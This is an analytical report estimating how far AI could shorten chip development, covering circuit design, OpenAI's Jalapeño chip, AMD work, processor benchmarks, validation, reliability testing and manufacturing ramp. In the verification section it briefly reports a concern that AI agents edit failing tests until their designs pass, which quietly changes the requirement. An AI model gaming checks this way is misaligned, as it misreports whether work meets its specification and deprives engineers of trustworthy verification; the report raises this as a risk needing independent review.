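The high case has eight cycles and half a week of analysis, which gives a speedup of 2.5. If four of the original 16 cycles confirmed that the finished process works repeatedly, AI couldn't simply remove them. It would have to choose experiments well enough to cut the other 12 cycles to four, a threefold reduction rather than the twofold reduction in the total. That seems possible for a device similar to existing ones, with good simulations and plenty of factory data, but experiments so far haven't shown a reduction that large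 across a full process.

Both cases exclude faster factory runs, because priority batches and dedicated lines depend mainly on money and management. We therefore judge that AI could speed up the process integration stage by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5.

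## Circuit design as work done on computers

Circuit designers turn a process design kit (PDK) and a specification into a layout, all of which are computer files. Software does most of the checking, so an AI agent can often test a change within minutes instead of waiting weeks for wafers.

Circuit design software is called electronic design automation, or EDA, and its largest suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the chip design researcher Igor Markov points out that programs took over wire routing, placement and logic synthesis long ago. The two years allotted to circuit design in the example path already account for that automation, so AI can save time only on the remaining work.

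Much of circuit design resembles a learning cycle, with a software run in place of a factory run. Suppose a tool takes eight hours to lay out one block of a chip, and an engineer then takes four hours to study the result and choose the next change. If an agent does the engineer's part in ten minutes, each round takes just over eight hours instead of 12, a speedup of about 1.47 times. But a team can also rent more computers and try 20 changes at once, which is far cheaper than running 20 batches of wafers and may reduce the number of rounds needed.

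### From specification to sign-off

The specification states what the chip must do. Architects then decide its main parts and how data moves between them. People still make most of these decisions, partly because ordinary language is ambiguous. Wang gives the example that an instruction to preserve throughput could mean one transfer per clock cycle, a certain average rate, or a limit on delay when the receiver is busy. An agent that picks the wrong meaning may use it in both the circuit and the tests, so that the circuit passes despite the error.

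AI can also explore narrower architectural questions. Borivoje Nikolić and Sagar Karandikar at the University of California, Berkeley, used a system called ArchAgent to search for better rules for choosing which data a processor drops from its cache, a small, fast memory. In two days it found a rule that raised instructions per clock cycle by 5.3 percent over the best earlier rule on Google's multi-core workloads. On older test programs that researchers had studied heavily, a 0.9 percent gain took 18 days. Karandikar told Tom's Hardware that people still supplied the ideas and guided the model.

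Agents are further along with RTL. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes agents that can write or modify RTL code, run several EDA tools, study the results and repeat until the design meets its targets. Nvidia trains its own models on its RTL and internal documents, which outside software suppliers can't see. In October, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that OpenAI and Synopsys are developing a model specifically to operate EDA tools.

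Verification checks that the RTL meets the specification. In simulation, engineers feed inputs to a model of the circuit and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Simulation covers only the cases they run, and a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case, or in every case up to a certain number of clock cycles.

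An equivalence check proves that two versions of a circuit behave the same way. This suits AI well because an agent can try unusual multiplier designs, and the check will reject any that behave differently from the original.

Wang stresses that a proof covers only the property someone wrote down, under the assumptions they made. He also worries about agents that edit a failing test until their design passes. Sometimes the test is wrong, but editing it changes the requirement, so he wants a separate reviewer to approve the edit. A second agent may not be enough for this review, because two agents with similar training can make the same mistake. AI can write tests and trace failures quickly, but people still have to decide whether the tests cover everything that matters.

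Layout turns the RTL into shapes for the masks. Google has used AlphaChip, a system trained by reinforcement learning, to arrange blocks of circuitry in three generations of its TPUs. Synopsys customers have completed more than 100 production tape-outs with DSO.ai, which searches for better ways to implement a given design. Markov is most optimistic about agents that supervise the whole sequence of tools. An experienced engineer can often tell early that a run will fail, and an agent that learned to do this could stop a three-day run after a few hours.

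Sign-off is the last set of checks before tape-out. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along the paths between storage elements and compares each total with the clock period. Signal-integrity analysis checks for wires that interfere with nearby wires. AI can help fix the faults these analyses find. Replacing the analysis programs with AI would be much riskier, because a missed fault could waste months of manufacturing.

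### Jalapeño from first hiring to deployment

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best evidence of what AI can do for a complete data-center chip, because the chip has been built and works. Published accounts of its schedule differ mostly because they cover different intervals.

According to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, the nine months that OpenAI counts began with the first RTL. Tape-out was in November 2025, so the first RTL must date from about February of that year. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a slide from OpenAI's conference talk that dated the idea for the architecture to late 2024. The 16 months that Shan and colleagues count began in mid-2024, with the first hiring.

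| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL to tape-out | About February 2025 | November 2025 | 9 months |
| First hiring to tape-out | Mid-2024 | November 2025 | About 16 months |
| Concept to public reveal | Late 2024 | June 2026 | Less than two years |
| First hiring to planned first deployment | Mid-2024 | End of 2026 | About two and a half years |

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that a chip like this used to take roughly 18 months to two years, often with existing circuits to build on. OpenAI started without any, and its nine months represent a speedup of 2 to 2.7. However, circuit design also includes the architecture, which took shape before the first RTL. If Ho's figures include that work, they should be compared with the 12 to 16 months OpenAI took from concept or first hiring to tape-out, and the speedup falls to between 1.1 and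 2.

OpenAI has revised the chip since that tape-out. The B0 version, which was in the factory by August 2026, delivers about 25 percent more performance per watt than A0. Tom's Hardware suggests that such a large gain may mean the new team overlooked something in the first design, though outsiders can't tell whether people or AI were responsible. The team may also have postponed some improvements to tape out sooner. If B0 is the version that goes into data centers in large numbers, design work on the product may have continued for up to 18 months after the first RTL.

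Deployment was still in its early stages at the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in place that year and more in 2027. Shan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would collect reliability data with its data-center partners through January, and that its next goal was 100 megawatts of the chips. The 300-megawatt installation that CNA described on December 1 was still under discussion, more than a year after tape-out.

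### How much time AI saved on Jalapeño

According to OpenAI, its models helped engineers explore different implementations and shortened the loops of design, measurement and verification. ServeTheHome reports that the team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Late changes are normally risky because engineers have to verify the design again, which suggests that verification had become much faster.

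The models also improved the chip's arithmetic circuits. At the conference, OpenAI reported gains of 56 percent over human designs for one kind of multiplier, 21 percent for a circuit that adds up products, and 10 percent for an accumulator, which keeps a running total. In a November 2026 account, OpenAI describes another multiplier that uses about 15 percent less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two.

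OpenAI's estimate of the area saved in the vector unit, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once, rose from 8 percent in August to 13 percent in November. Its estimate for the matrix unit stayed at 10 percent. These figures measure the quality of the circuits, not how many weeks AI saved. Smaller circuits may have saved some time by making it easier to fit everything on the chip.

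Nobody built the same chip without AI, so it is unknown how much of the saving was due to AI. The speedup from AI was 1.33 if the same team would have needed 12 months from first RTL without it, and 2 if the team would have needed 18. OpenAI credits its models, the close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, and Broadcom's experience with turning designs into silicon. Shan and colleagues also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and an exceptionally strong team.

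One of those decisions was to avoid immature technologies. Ho said the team didn't use 3D stacking, which places chips on top of one another, or co-packaged optics, which puts optical links in the same package as the processor. It also used the standard EDA tools for sign-off, because "there's no real alternative today." He expects AI to speed up later chips too, but he wouldn't promise nine months for each. He doubts that OpenAI will run such fast projects back to back, because the underlying technologies have to mature and a slightly better chip wouldn't justify replacing a fleet.

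According to All About Circuits, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it "was very surprising to us" how much the company's models shortened the schedule. Yet the team began in early 2025 with GPT-o3 mini, a far weaker model than those available in late 2026. Wang cites a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers, but cautions that the result doesn't measure current tools. A team starting the same chip today would probably get more help from AI than OpenAI did.

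### AMD's processors

OpenAI's November account also describes work for AMD, which makes graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Chip designers often judge a circuit by its power, performance and area (PPA). An OpenAI model rewrote RTL for AMD's flagship GPU and improved PPA by up to 14 percent over circuits that AMD had already optimized heavily. The model used Synopsys tools to check that each rewrite left the circuit's behavior unchanged.

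AMD included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing and added others to the files for future versions. It also confirmed single-digit gains on important blocks of its next flagship CPU. This is more convincing than a benchmark score because a mistake in a production chip would cost AMD a lot of money.

OpenAI says the GPU work achieved in less than five months what would take roughly a year at AMD's usual rate of improving its circuits, a speedup of at least 2.4 times. A new GPU also needs an architecture, a layout and sign-off, so AMD won't necessarily finish one in five months instead of a year. The 14 percent improvement is the best result, and a typical block may have improved less. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose which models it used.

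### Tests on small processors

OpenAI measured how its models have improved at chip design by testing them on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a free standard that defines the instructions a processor can execute. PicoRV32 is a compact design for FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture. Ibex runs inside a security chip called OpenTitan.

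In the first task, the model received the processor's RTL and had to increase its throughput:

Instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

A change can improve one factor and harm the other. A processor that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 400 million cycles per second completes 200 million instructions per second. A redesign that completes 0.8 instructions per cycle but runs at only 300 million cycles per second would complete 240 million, or 20 percent more.

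OpenAI checked each design in simulation and scored it zero if it failed or took up more than 16 times the original area. For the rest, OpenAI measured instructions per cycle on programs the model hadn't seen and estimated the clock speed with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. The best throughput observed under the same limits counted as 1.0. With about 112,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

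In the second task, each model designed a processor from written requirements and templates for connecting it to the rest of the system. All five models scored higher on this than on improving the existing RTL. OpenAI says this is probably because a model starting from scratch could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters, that did little for the test programs. A customer who needed those features wouldn't accept the faster processor.

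The evaluation's 9,881 scored runs are good evidence that the models are improving, but weaker evidence of how they would perform on a commercial chip. The limit of 16 times the original area is very generous, and Yosys estimated the clock speed without a finished physical layout. OpenAI recommends tighter area limits, required features and timing checks after physical synthesis, which accounts for where the gates will sit. The scores also don't measure how long the models took compared with human engineers.

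Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that an agent system from the start-up Verkor turned a 219-word specification into a finished layout for a small processor in 12 hours. The processor, VerCore, starts at most one instruction per clock cycle and has a clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz. Kundu compares its benchmark score of 3,261 to that of an entry-level Intel chip from 2011.

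Verkor had not manufactured VerCore and had only compared its behavior with that of a standard RISC-V simulator. The layout used ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometer process, so manufacturing the processor would require a new layout for a real factory's process. The 12-hour run still shows that an agent can now take a simple design through all the main steps without an engineer running each tool.

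Architect Labs made a similar claim for a larger design, an AI accelerator called Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then generated and verified the logic in a project that took less than two weeks. Redwood runs AI models with more than a billion parameters on an FPGA, but the company hasn't taped it out. Its claim of 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer relies on projections for a Samsung process.

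### What tenfold and fiftyfold claims measure

Synopsys has reported a speedup of up to 50 times for one workflow, which ends when the RTL has passed its checks. Wang points out that this figure leaves out the rest of the project. If the workflow takes six of the 24 months of circuit design, a tool that makes it 50 times faster would shorten the stage to 18.1 months, a speedup of 1.32 times. A tool that makes it ten times faster would shorten the stage to 18.6 months, a speedup of 1.29 times, so tape-out would come only about two weeks later than with the faster tool.

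Some speedups of around ten times apply to much smaller tasks. In Markov's example, engineers explain in ordinary language how the metal network that supplies power to a chip should look, and somebody then turns the explanation into a formal description that a tool can use. Markov says this step used to take a couple of days and now takes a couple of hours. Counting two working days as 16 hours, that is eight times faster and saves 14 hours each time. Engineers still have to check the result.

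Wang also warns against multiplying such claims. Synopsys reports that DSO.ai more than triples productivity in layout work. Even if that meant layout took a third of the time, and RTL work became fifty times faster, the combined speedup would be less than the 150 obtained by multiplying the two gains. If each task originally took six months, the total would fall from 12 months to 2.1, a speedup of 5.7. If chip design also included 12 months of work that didn't change, the whole stage would be only 1.7 times faster.

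### When the device is new

Jalapeño's engineers could rely on TSMC's experience with N3P. A mature process comes with libraries of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. Each cell has a layout and tables of its delay and power use at different voltages and temperatures. Synthesis software builds the chip from these cells, and timing analysis uses their delays.

A new device has no such library. Engineers first have to measure many devices and fit a compact model, a set of equations that predicts the device's current from the voltages on it. They then design each cell, simulate it with the model and fill in the cell's tables. AI could do much of the design and simulation, but the measurements have to come from the wafers made during process integration. The measurements will change as long as process engineers keep changing the recipe.

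Small errors in the model can make a layout unusable. Suppose a signal has to pass through 20 gates within a clock period of 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If the model predicts 45 picoseconds per gate, the signal should take 900 picoseconds and arrive in time. If the real gates are 15 percent slower than predicted, it takes 1,035 picoseconds and arrives too late. An agent might repair the layout in days instead of the weeks engineers would have needed, so AI makes it less risky to start with a preliminary PDK. But the team still can't finish sign-off until it has reliable numbers.

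Devices that compute in a different way make circuits harder to check and synthesize. The digital equivalence check relies on every output being exactly 0 or 1. In analog in-memory computing, the same calculation may give 98 one time and 102 the next when the exact answer is 100. Whether that is acceptable depends on the neural network that uses the result, so engineers have to simulate the network with realistic errors and agree on a tolerance. Ordinary synthesis software also can't turn RTL into a set of conductances, so someone has to write new tools for an agent to use.

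AI models also have fewer examples to learn from. Nvidia's specialized models benefit from years of the company's own designs, and no company has such an archive for a device that has never been in production. But Nikolić observes that people who move a circuit to a new process tend to assume that its old structure is still close to the best, and AI may be less likely to keep it. A model called AnalogGenie already proposes new structures for analog circuits. Exploring new structures could be an advantage for an unfamiliar device, provided the compact model is accurate enough to evaluate them with.

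Circuit design is easiest when the new device behaves like an ordinary transistor. A nanosheet transistor, for example, needs new cells and tables, but designers can reuse the logic and most of the RTL from earlier chips.

### The speedup for circuit design

The table divides the example path's two years of circuit design into parts. As with the earlier stages, the durations are judgments.

| Part of the work | Old duration (months) | With low speedup | With high speedup |
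|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Compact models and cell library | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| RTL and verification | 9 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Layout | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Sign-off and final corrections | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Circuit design** | **24** | **16** | **6** |

In the low case, the device is unfamiliar and its measurements keep changing, so the library takes almost as long as before. AI nearly halves the time for RTL and verification, but reviewers need to approve changes and the layout has to follow each revision of the PDK. The total is 16 months, which happens to be how long Jalapeño took from first hiring to tape-out, though Jalapeño didn't need a new library.

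The high case of six months assumes a device that behaves much like a transistor, stable measurements, and agents considerably better than those OpenAI had in 2025. It is ambitious, because Jalapeño took nine months and the six months must also cover the architecture and a new library. But the AMD results and the small processors suggest that RTL and verification can take much less time. A tenfold speedup would leave only about ten weeks for all the work, including the library and sign-off, which seems too little for a large chip on a new device. The estimated speedup for the circuit design stage is therefore 1.5 to 4 times.

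## Validation and the tests that need a fixed time

After tape-out, a team waits months for its first chips. Engineers must then test whether the chips work, show that they will last for years, and qualify the servers and racks built around them. AI can speed up the analysis in all three tasks, but it can do much less to shorten the wait for the factory, a replacement part, or a test that has to run for 1,000 hours.

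Wang notes that people often confuse validation, which engineers do once for each design, with production screening, in which a factory tests every chip it makes for defects.

### Finding faults in the first chips

Engineers power up the first chips, run programs on them at different voltages and temperatures, and compare the results with simulation. A simulator that runs 1,000 clock cycles a second needs about 12 days to cover what a one-gigahertz chip does in one second, so the real chip soon runs into situations that nobody simulated.

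Finding the cause of a fault is harder on a real chip than in a simulation, where an engineer can look at every signal and repeat a run exactly. *Chat Debugging* (2026) explains that engineers can observe and control much less on a manufactured chip, and may not be able to reproduce a fault. A language model can help by reading logs, suggesting causes and writing the next test. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* surveyed 604 engineers and found that debugging was already among the leading uses of AI. About 83 percent used AI beyond trials, though only 9 percent called it broadly integrated into their work. The survey was about verification, which has better tools than work on finished chips.

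A wrong diagnosis can waste more time than AI saves. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) describes ten occasions on which a language model, or the developer following its advice, was confident and wrong. After about 84,000 checks, the design was said to have no failures. Longer tests then found a bug, which was misdiagnosed twice before it was proved not to be random. Another fault was blamed on unreliable driver software for months, but the cause was a hardware register that kept an old value through a reset. The accelerator ran on an FPGA, which can be reprogrammed, but on a chip with fixed circuits the wrong fix could waste a whole respin.

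### What a respin costs

Wang gives a formula for the expected time to a working chip:

Expected time = first-pass time + *p*₁*D*₁ + *p*₂*D*₂ + …

Here *p*₁ is the probability of a first respin and *D*₁ is the delay it adds, *p*₂ and *D*₂ are the probability and delay for a second, and so on. The example path's one year of validation could be the expected time for an eight-month first pass with an 80 percent chance of a five-month respin, because 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 12. Adding a 40 percent chance of a second five-month respin would raise the expected time to 14 months.

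SK hynix's HBM4, a new generation of high-bandwidth memory, shows how long a correction can take. According to TweakTown's *SK hynix makes 'significant' progress in NVIDIA's extensive HBM4 tests* (2026), citing a Korean newspaper, Nvidia began qualifying the memory in October 2025 and found defects in some circuits. SK hynix changed the circuits and the manufacturing process, and delivered improved chips in January, less than four months after qualification began. It still had to send Nvidia more samples over the following months. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, cites an analyst firm's view that HBM4 qualification slightly delayed production of Nvidia's Rubin processors.

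The best-known figures on respins come from the Wilson Research Group's survey for Siemens EDA, which sells verification software. In the 2024 survey, 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75 percent were behind schedule, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5 percent succeeded with their first silicon and that most projects were again late.

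Siemens EDA has a commercial reason to stress the problem, and the participants reported their own results. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 320 of the 604 participants worked on manufactured chips, while the rest worked on FPGA projects, and that processor and AI accelerator teams were especially well represented. Those teams' chips are probably harder to get right than most.

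The trend is also uncertain. The 2022 figure was 24 percent, but Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing it directly with later figures, because in 2024 the company switched from recruiting through industry lists to using a sample provider. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the 2024 sample came from industry lists. If so, even the fall from 14 to 5 percent may partly reflect a change in who was surveyed.

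A company may respin a chip to improve its performance rather than to fix a failure, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño's B0, so the true success rate may be higher than 5 percent. But even if it were several times higher, most projects would need at least one respin.

Preventing a five-month respin saves as much time as cutting RTL and verification from nine months to four. Suppose AI finishes the RTL two months early. If the team tapes out immediately, it gains two months. If it instead uses one of those months for extra verification, it tapes out only one month early. But if that verification cuts the chance of a respin from 80 to 40 percent, the expected respin delay falls from four months to two, and the expected gain is three months. The extra month is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a respin by more than 20 percentage points.

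AI can't prevent every kind of respin. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that functional flaws were the leading cause of respins in the 2022 survey, ahead of analog problems and power consumption. Better verification could catch the flaws that were design errors, but it would probably miss those that came from wrong or changed specifications.

### How engineers age a chip quickly

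A data-center operator may want a chip to last ten years, but the chipmaker can't test it for ten years before selling it. Heat speeds up many of the chemical and physical changes that wear out a chip, so engineers run chips in ovens and calculate how much normal use the test represents. They usually use the Arrhenius equation:

*A* = exp[(*E*ₐ/*k*) × (1/*T*(use) − 1/*T*(test))]

Here *A* is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents. *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. *E*ₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier that atoms or charges must overcome for the damage to occur. Heat speeds up the damage more when the activation energy is higher.

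The table compares a test at 125°C with normal use at 55°C.

| Activation energy | *A* | Normal use represented by 1,000 hours | Test needed for ten years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years | 23 weeks |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years | 13 weeks |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years | 7 weeks |

The same 1,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks, can therefore represent about nine years of use or only about two and a half. Engineers know the main kinds of damage and their activation energies for a familiar transistor, but for a new device they must measure these before they can interpret the test.

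Engineers can estimate the activation energy of a failure by aging devices at two temperatures. If a typical device fails after 1,000 hours at 150°C, it should last about 3,340 hours at 125°C if the activation energy is 0.7 eV, and about 2,370 hours if it is 0.5 eV. Telling the two apart takes more than three months. Hotter ovens would give an answer sooner, but they might cause damage that never happens in normal use, such as a change in a film's crystal structure. Engineers can start these measurements on test wafers during process integration, which keeps most of the wait out of the validation stage, though the finished chip still needs its own test.

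Heat also doesn't speed up every kind of failure equally, so engineers use other tests for damage from high voltage, humidity, and repeated heating and cooling. A new device needs new measurements for those too.

### Whether models can replace the oven

A good model could shorten some of these tests. Many devices wear out gradually, and the drift in a transistor's switching voltage often follows a power law. It grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ, where *t* is time. Suppose the voltage has drifted by 10 millivolts after 100 hours and the limit at 1,000 hours is 20 millivolts. If *n* is 0.25, the drift at 1,000 hours will be about 18 millivolts and the device will pass. If engineers trust the model, they can stop after 100 hours and save more than five weeks.

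But if *n* is 0.35, the drift will reach 22 millivolts and the device will fail. AI could learn the right exponent from old data for a transistor that engineers have tested for decades, but for a new device it would need results from long tests to know whether short tests predict them. The model might also leave out a kind of damage that is still unknown, as the trapped charge in ferroelectric memory once was. Models are therefore more likely to shorten tests for the second or third product that uses a device than for the first.

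A common qualification test can miss rare failures. It uses 231 chips, 77 from each of three production batches, and allows no failures. If one chip in 1,000 has a fault, there is a 79 percent chance that none of the 231 has it. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will fail, engineers must test about 3,000 chips and see no failures. Testing more chips doesn't replace testing them for longer. Running 10,000 chips for 100 hours gives as many chip-hours as running 1,000 for 1,000 hours, but it can't reveal a part that wears out after 500 hours.

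One fault in 1,000 is a realistic figure. ZenML's summary of research by Meta gives about that rate for silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Silent Data Errors Are So Hard to Find* describes a processor core at Meta that correctly gave 142 as the whole-number part of 1.1⁵² but gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1⁵³. A test that ran only the first calculation would have passed the core.

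Analysis can also identify tests that seem redundant. Wang cites a study at the chipmaker NXP that proposed dropping 42 to 74 percent of the test items for some chips, though test time might not fall by the same proportion. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, argue that too many defective chips already pass manufacturing tests. Running fewer tests could make this worse unless the remaining ones catch more defects.

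Better tests are possible, but showing that they work can take thousands of servers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* describes software that adds error checks to ordinary programs. On more than 3,000 servers, these checks found 39 percent more defective machines than the programs' own checks. Meta (2025) keeps testing machines after deployment and covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used data from 35 million hours of GPU use to study silent corruption in AI training. A group of 231 chips would need 17 years to reach that total. Heating the chips in an oven could shorten this for faults that heat brings on, but not for a fault that depends on the numbers in a calculation.

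Operators can therefore deploy a chip before they know all its rare faults, if they keep looking for them. The risk is easier to accept for a new chip made of familiar transistors than for one made of a new kind of device, which could develop the same fault in every machine at once.

### Complete servers and racks

Chips that pass every test individually can still fail when used together. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that separate teams may check the hardware, firmware and power behavior, and that some of their assumptions may conflict only when engineers start up the real system.

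Rare faults also become common in large systems. If each connection has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, a board with ten connections will almost always work, but a rack with 5,000 has a 39 percent chance of at least one bad connection.

Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 rack links 72 Blackwell GPUs. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia redesigns 72-GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat* relayed a report that the processors overheated when linked in these racks and that Nvidia had asked suppliers for several design changes. The report was based on unnamed employees and customers. Nvidia responded that such changes were "normal and expected," according to The Decoder's *Nvidia reportedly faces thermal challenges with 72-chip Blackwell server racks*.

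Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that suppliers spent several months working on overheating, leaks, software bugs and faulty communication between chips. The GB200 racks began shipping at the end of the first quarter of 2025. Testing one chip on a bench could not have revealed the leaks or the problems of coordinating so many processors.

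AI could have helped by predicting hot spots before anyone built a rack and by searching logs for the cause of failed connections. But suppliers would still have had to make and install new parts, then run the rack under load long enough to see whether it overheated or leaked again.

### The speedup for validation

The table divides the example path's year of validation into parts. It assumes that engineers measured the new device's activation energy during process integration and found it high enough for a six-week aging test to be sufficient. The durations are estimates based on judgment.

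| Part of the work | Old duration (months) | With low speedup | With high speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first chips | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding faults in them | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Aging test | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Qualifying servers and racks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Expected respin delay | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| **Validation** | **12** | **11** | **7** |

In the low case, AI speeds up debugging a little and lowers the chance of a respin from 80 to 70 percent. In the high case, better verification cuts that chance to 25 percent, and faster diagnosis shortens a respin from five months to four. The high case is optimistic, because first-silicon success in the Siemens EDA survey fell to 5 percent even though most participants were already using AI. Chips may have become more complicated faster than the tools improved, and a new device would add problems of its own.

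The first factory run and the aging test take 4.5 months in both cases, so even if AI eliminated everything else, validation would be only 2.7 times faster. Wang's hypothetical scenarios use speedups of 1.05 to 1.5 for work on finished chips, but he counts respins separately. This report's judgment is that AI would speed up the validation stage, including respins, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

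## Manufacturing ramp and the limits of equipment, yield and power

The ramp from the first qualified product to the volume that a data-center operator needs can be long. TSMC began volume production on its N2 process at the end of 2025, but according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), N2 brought in only 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30 percent for N3.

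The length of the ramp depends on factory space, tools, yield, memory, packaging and powered racks, and some of this work has to start before the chip qualifies. SemiWiki quotes C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. A foundry that waited for qualification before starting construction would exceed the example path's two-year ramp. In July 2026 Wei said that A14, the process after N2, would take five to seven years in total from development to high volume. That estimate probably assumes that factory construction and process development overlap.

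### Building a factory

TrendForce cites a study by the Georgetown University research center CSET in which 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, to go from groundbreaking to production. The table adds averages for the 2010s from Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* and more recent estimates that Herbert Blaschitz of the factory builder Exyte gave to Semiconductor Digest. His estimates also include time for permits and design.

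| Place | Average, 1990–2020 (months) | Average, 2010s (months) | Exyte's estimate (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 30 | 38 |
| Europe | – | – | 34 |
| China | – | 22 | – |
| Taiwan | 21 | 21 | About 20 |
| South Korea | 20 | – | – |
| Japan | 19 | – | – |

Builders in Taiwan finish a factory in about half the 38 months it takes in the United States, so 38 months is not the minimum. Blaschitz attributes much of the gap to experience. Taiwanese crews build factories so often that they can work from drawings with half the detail Western crews need.

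AI can replace a little of that experience. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* describes a large North American project that used AI to compare construction schedules. The team found more than 90 improvements and cut two months, or 10 percent, from the planned schedule. That saving is useful but much smaller than Taiwan's lead of about 18 months.

Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning," testing a digital model of the factory before it is built. Exyte sells this service. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* reports savings in energy and operating costs for its German example, but no time savings.

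### Waiting for tools

A large factory holds about 2,000 tools. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is trying to cut the time to build and test each machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If ASML kept the same number of machines in progress and its suppliers could keep up, it would finish about 40 percent more each year.

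Buyers wait much longer than 22 weeks because of the queue. ASML (2026) planned capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027, and was looking into a further 30 percent for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110. By July it had sold nearly all of its output through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reported in October that ASML couldn't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 and wouldn't complete the first phase of its new site until 2029. Some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

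TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, nevertheless said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion, because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. The shortage therefore matters most to companies that have not already ordered machines. A start-up with a new device would probably have to wait years for them, while a foundry that adopted the same device could use machines it had already ordered. ASML also sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers, but these help only companies that already have the machines.

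### Yield and the value of volume

A dust particle or a flaw in a film can ruin a chip. If fatal defects land at random, the share of chips without any is

*Y* = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Here *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter and *A* is the chip's area. A large data-center processor might cover 8 square centimeters. With 0.3 defects per square centimeter, only 9 percent would work. If engineers cut the defect density to 0.1, the yield would rise to 45 percent, and the same wafers would supply five times as many processors. For a phone chip of 1 square centimeter, the yield would rise only from 74 to 90 percent. Makers of small chips can therefore start using a new process sooner.

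The formula is a simplification, because real defects often cluster and large processors include spare circuits that may keep a chip with one fault usable. But the formula still helps in judging early results. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC's A14 process had reached a yield of nearly 90 percent on a 256-megabit memory test chip, two years before planned volume production. A processor with 40 times the area of that test chip and the same density of defects would have a yield of 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent.

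Engineers reduce defects by tracing them to their causes, which can require processing many wafers. Suppose a worn part in one machine leaves a ring of dead chips on one wafer in 200, and engineers need to see ten such wafers to find the part. They would have to process about 2,000 wafers, which would take four months on a pilot line that makes 500 a month but three days in a factory that makes 20,000 a month.

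If AI could find the cause from three bad wafers instead of ten, the wait would be only five weeks on the pilot line and would fall from three days to one in the large factory. AI can therefore save the most time early in the ramp, when wafers are scarce. Engineers still have to confirm that each fix works on new wafers, which may take months to reach the final tests.

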